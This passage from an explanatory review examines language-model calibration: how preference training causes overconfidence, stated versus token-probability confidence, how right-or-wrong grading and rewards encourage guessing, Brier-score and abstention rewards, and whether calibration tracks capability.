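Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Falcon 7B did little better than guessing, so many of its right answers were lucky, and no measure of confidence can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Accuracy doesn't fully determine resolution, though, since SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate but had very different resolution.

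Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability below which a model should decline to answer. Declining those low-probability questions substantially raised the models' scores when mistakes were penalised. The researchers conclude that post-training distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it. However, they tested no base models and rely on Kadavath and colleagues for the comparison.

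This is fairly good evidence that something related to judgement improves with capability. It only partly supports the coupling claim, because resolution improved rather than calibration, and all the models had been through post-training.

### How preference training causes overconfidence

If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a model that matched their preferences would give the preferred reply 70% of the two replies' combined probability. Preference training often pushes that share much closer to 100%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

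Their remedy is to train models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with ordinary log loss on the correct letter. They tested it on four models, using 2,000 new questions from the same datasets. The table gives the calibration errors, including those for a simpler remedy, a single temperature adjustment.

| Model | After preference training | After a temperature adjustment | After further training |
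|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The further training also raised accuracy slightly, without undoing the benefits of preference training. When GPT-4 compared the retrained models' replies with those of the originals, the retrained models won 46% to 62% of the time. Calibration error also fell on a dataset not used in the training.

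Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were badly calibrated, and found that the official Llama-3.1-8B was already decently calibrated. So their results show that the damage can be repaired, but not how common it is.

Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error to this remedy made almost no difference, which suggests that log loss produced most of the improvement. That fits the theory of local loss optimality, but it weakens the link between calibration and pretraining. Log loss pushes a model towards calibration about whatever outcomes it is scored on. In pretraining those are the next tokens of documents, while here they were the letters in an answer key. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it guessed at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

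### Confidence stated in words

Assistants can also say how sure they are. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Companies generally didn't release token probabilities for these assistants, so Tian and colleagues instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed in meaning. The paper therefore compares assertion calibration with answer calibration, although other researchers often cite it for the finding that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities.

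They used TriviaQA, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, and got these calibration errors:

| Model and measure of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
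| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking a model for four guesses, each with its own probability, usually improved its calibration a lot. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people are less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not help.

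The advantage of stated confidence wasn't universal. On both the science questions and the misconceptions, Claude 1's single stated probability was worse calibrated than the agreement among its answers. Kim and Kang's small open models did much worse than the commercial assistants, with an average calibration error of 0.43 for stated confidence and 0.31 for token scores. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the text before the answer determined which measure had the lower error. So some assistants could state calibrated probabilities in 2023, but there is no reason to expect this of every post-trained model.

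On questions about common misconceptions, even the lowest errors were around 0.2. Agreement among sampled answers was a poor guide to the truth on these questions, and asking the assistant for a probability only partly corrected for this.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others right. Model A outputs "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses on all 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, B's 30 mistakes would reduce its score to 40, below A's 60.

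Kalai and colleagues use a comparison like this to explain why hallucinations survive post-training. Most tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will favour B. They think a few extra hallucination tests won't change this as long as the main ones keep rewarding guesses. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which also calls for benchmark reform, lists an April 2026 version of their paper under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which emphasises grading rather than pretraining.

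Training can create the same incentive directly. Developers train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Any confidence level the model states has no effect on the reward.

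### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the stated confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals

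p − p(1 − p) = p²

If a model's answer is 60% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it claims certainty. When stated confidence matches the probability p of being right, the expected score is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would score 0. Replacing the Brier term with log loss would also fail, even though log loss is what makes pretrained models calibrated. The 60% answer would then average 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, and the absurd answer would again score higher. This can't happen in pretraining, because the document determines what the model has to predict, whereas an assistant chooses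 which claim to make and can choose one whose truth or falsity is obvious.

Damani and colleagues started from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

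| | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained to be correct | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the abstract, ordinary training "hurts calibration", but on HotpotQA the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. It fell because the model got more answers right, not because it learned which answers to be less confident in. The model trained only to be correct was right 63.0% of the time on HotpotQA and 53.9% of the time on the other datasets. If it had stated complete confidence in every answer, its calibration errors would have been 0.37 and 0.46, which match the errors it actually had. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from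 wrong ones.

The base model was right 40% of the time on HotpotQA, and its average stated confidence was about 93%, assuming it erred only by being overconfident. Training for correctness raised that confidence to about 100%, which made the model's existing overconfidence worse.

The Brier-trained model is much better, but its calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. It sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradict each other. If a model answers 1912 on one attempt and 1915 on another, with 70% confidence each time, the two probabilities add up to 140%, but they shouldn't exceed 100% because at most one of the answers can be right.

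More recent work rewards abstention too. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on answerable and unanswerable questions and rewarded for declining the unanswerable ones and then giving a useful clarification. It became better at abstaining without losing performance on questions it could answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies rewards for both confidence and abstention to models that answer from retrieved documents, and reports lower calibration error on three sets of questions. That error covers only the questions the models answered. A model that skips hard questions will be right more often on the rest, which leaves less room for overconfidence, so better-judged confidence may not explain the whole reduction.

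### Whether reasoning helps

The evidence on reasoning models' confidence is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models state better calibrated confidence than similar models without reasoning training in every set-up tested. However, some of the models rarely considered their confidence unprompted, so the researchers had to force them to. According to Damani and colleagues, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are overconfident and that deeper reasoning can make this worse, although reflecting on their reasoning can help. Damani and colleagues also cite a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training often made models worse at abstaining.

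These findings may be compatible, because a model can reason about a question without considering whether its answer is right. A long argument for an answer can raise a model's confidence in it without exposing any weakness in the argument. Damani and colleagues tested the effect of having models write an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a confidence score. On HotpotQA, the analysis reduced calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03 in the Brier-trained model and from 0.37 to 0.34 in the model trained only to be correct. The choice of reward affected calibration much more than the analysis did.

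Reasoning also changes what token probabilities mean. Suppose a model writes "so the album came out in 1974" in its reasoning and then gives its final answer. The token "1974" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the album came out that year. A probability of 0.99 may therefore forecast the text accurately while greatly overstating the chance that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues give this as the reason token probabilities in final answers were so overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36.

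### Changing one kind of calibration without the other

Next-token calibration and assertion calibration can vary independently. If a model always writes its most probable token, changing the temperature alters its next-token calibration but not its assertions, because the same token remains the most probable.

A correction can also change what a model asserts without changing its probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* describes a method that replaces some of a speaker's certainty phrases, for example by changing 30% of the uses of "Likely" to "Maybe". The method uses a record of how often claims with each phrase were true and needs no access to the neural network. It applies to radiologists as well as to language models.

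Post-training can separate the calibration of a model's probabilities from that of its stated confidence, though less neatly. Preference training makes the probabilities some models assign to answer letters less well calibrated, and training with a Brier reward can produce well-calibrated statements of confidence. Damani and colleagues' main results don't include the token probabilities of their Brier-trained model, so they don't show both changes in one model. Tian and colleagues come closer for answer calibration. They found that ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions had half the calibration error of confidence estimated from the agreement among its answers.

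OpenAI, Plaut and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues all measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the model's choice of letter is checked against an answer key. Their results don't show how post-training affects calibration over ordinary text. Post-training probably changes that calibration, since it no longer trains the model to predict documents.

### The coupling argument in three versions

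The coupling argument needs two premises: that pretraining makes models better calibrated as they become more capable, and that calibration is central to good judgement. The argument equivocates unless "calibration" means the same thing in both.

The claim about pretraining is well supported if it refers to next-token calibration. But even GPT-2 had so little calibration error, at least on the usual average, that more capable models have hardly any room to improve. The premise that such calibration amounts to good judgement fails, because trigram models also meet this standard, and so would a perfect predictor of superstitious text.

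With answer calibration, both premises are partly true. Nakkiran and colleagues found answer calibration in base models that answered directly, but it didn't improve with size, so their result doesn't support a link with capability. The premise about judgement is more plausible than before, because answer calibration concerns the truth when the answer key is right. But answer calibration still leaves out resolution, which the model that guessed letters at random lacked completely.

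The argument that post-training does damage is strongest here, but the comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the damage comes from preference training rather than from post-training in general.

The premise about judgement is most convincing if "calibrated" means assertion calibration. Someone whose confident claims are usually true, and whose hesitant ones are true less often, does much of what we expect of a person with good judgement. But under this meaning, the claim about pretraining fails. The Qwen base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated before any post-training, so post-training can't have caused the problem. Training with a suitable reward then largely fixed it on familiar questions.

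The evidence against this last version is weaker than it looks because it comes mainly from one 7-billion-parameter base model that had not been trained to state probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues' models were better at judging their own answers, but their confidence was expressed as the probability of the word "True", which a reader would not see.

None of the three versions makes both premises true, so the charge of equivocation stands against the argument as people usually put it.

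### A better argument for coupling

A defender can instead argue that pretraining gives a base model the information that judgement needs, and that post-training then teaches it to use that information, for example to give advice.

There is good evidence that a post-trained model can have information about its own reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Damani and colleagues trained a model only to be correct, and its stated confidence was useless for separating right answers on HotpotQA from wrong ones. Yet the probabilities of the tokens in its answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) takes this information from the base model and uses it to correct the post-trained model's confidence, without changing either model's parameters.

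Making the information usable also takes little training. Plaut and colleagues needed 20 labelled questions to set a threshold, and Xiao and colleagues needed 3,000 to restore calibration. Neither set could have taught a model much about the world compared with what it learns in pretraining.

There is weaker evidence that a model learns a general skill of using this information. The Brier-trained model's calibration error was seven times as large on other datasets as on HotpotQA. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimates also transferred poorly from trivia to other tasks. Post-training seems partly to teach a model how often it is right about a particular kind of question. It also can't teach a model to use information the model doesn't have, such as evidence against a mistake that nobody in the training text disputes.

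Anyone who makes the new argument concedes most of what critics of the old one wanted. They accept that predicting text and judging claims are different tasks, since otherwise the model would have nothing left to learn in post-training. The new argument also no longer depends on calibration. Plaut and colleagues imagine a model that gives a probability of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The model is miscalibrated, but its probabilities are enough to tell which answers to trust.

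The defender also has to give up the idea that judgement comes automatically with capability. Damani and colleagues trained two models from the same base model with different rewards. The models were almost equally accurate on HotpotQA, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the difference in reward left one expressing certainty in practically every answer and the other almost perfectly calibrated.

The remaining claim is that more capable base models have more potential for good judgement. If so, the same post-training should produce better-judged confidence when it starts from a stronger base model. Plaut and colleagues' results for the Llama models fit this, since the larger model in each generation had better resolution. The Yi models fit it less well, since resolution rose by less than one percentage point between 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. A direct test would train base models of several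 sizes with the same Brier reward, then compare their stated confidence on questions of matched difficulty, including questions many people get wrong. Damani and colleagues used only one size of model, so they couldn't test this.
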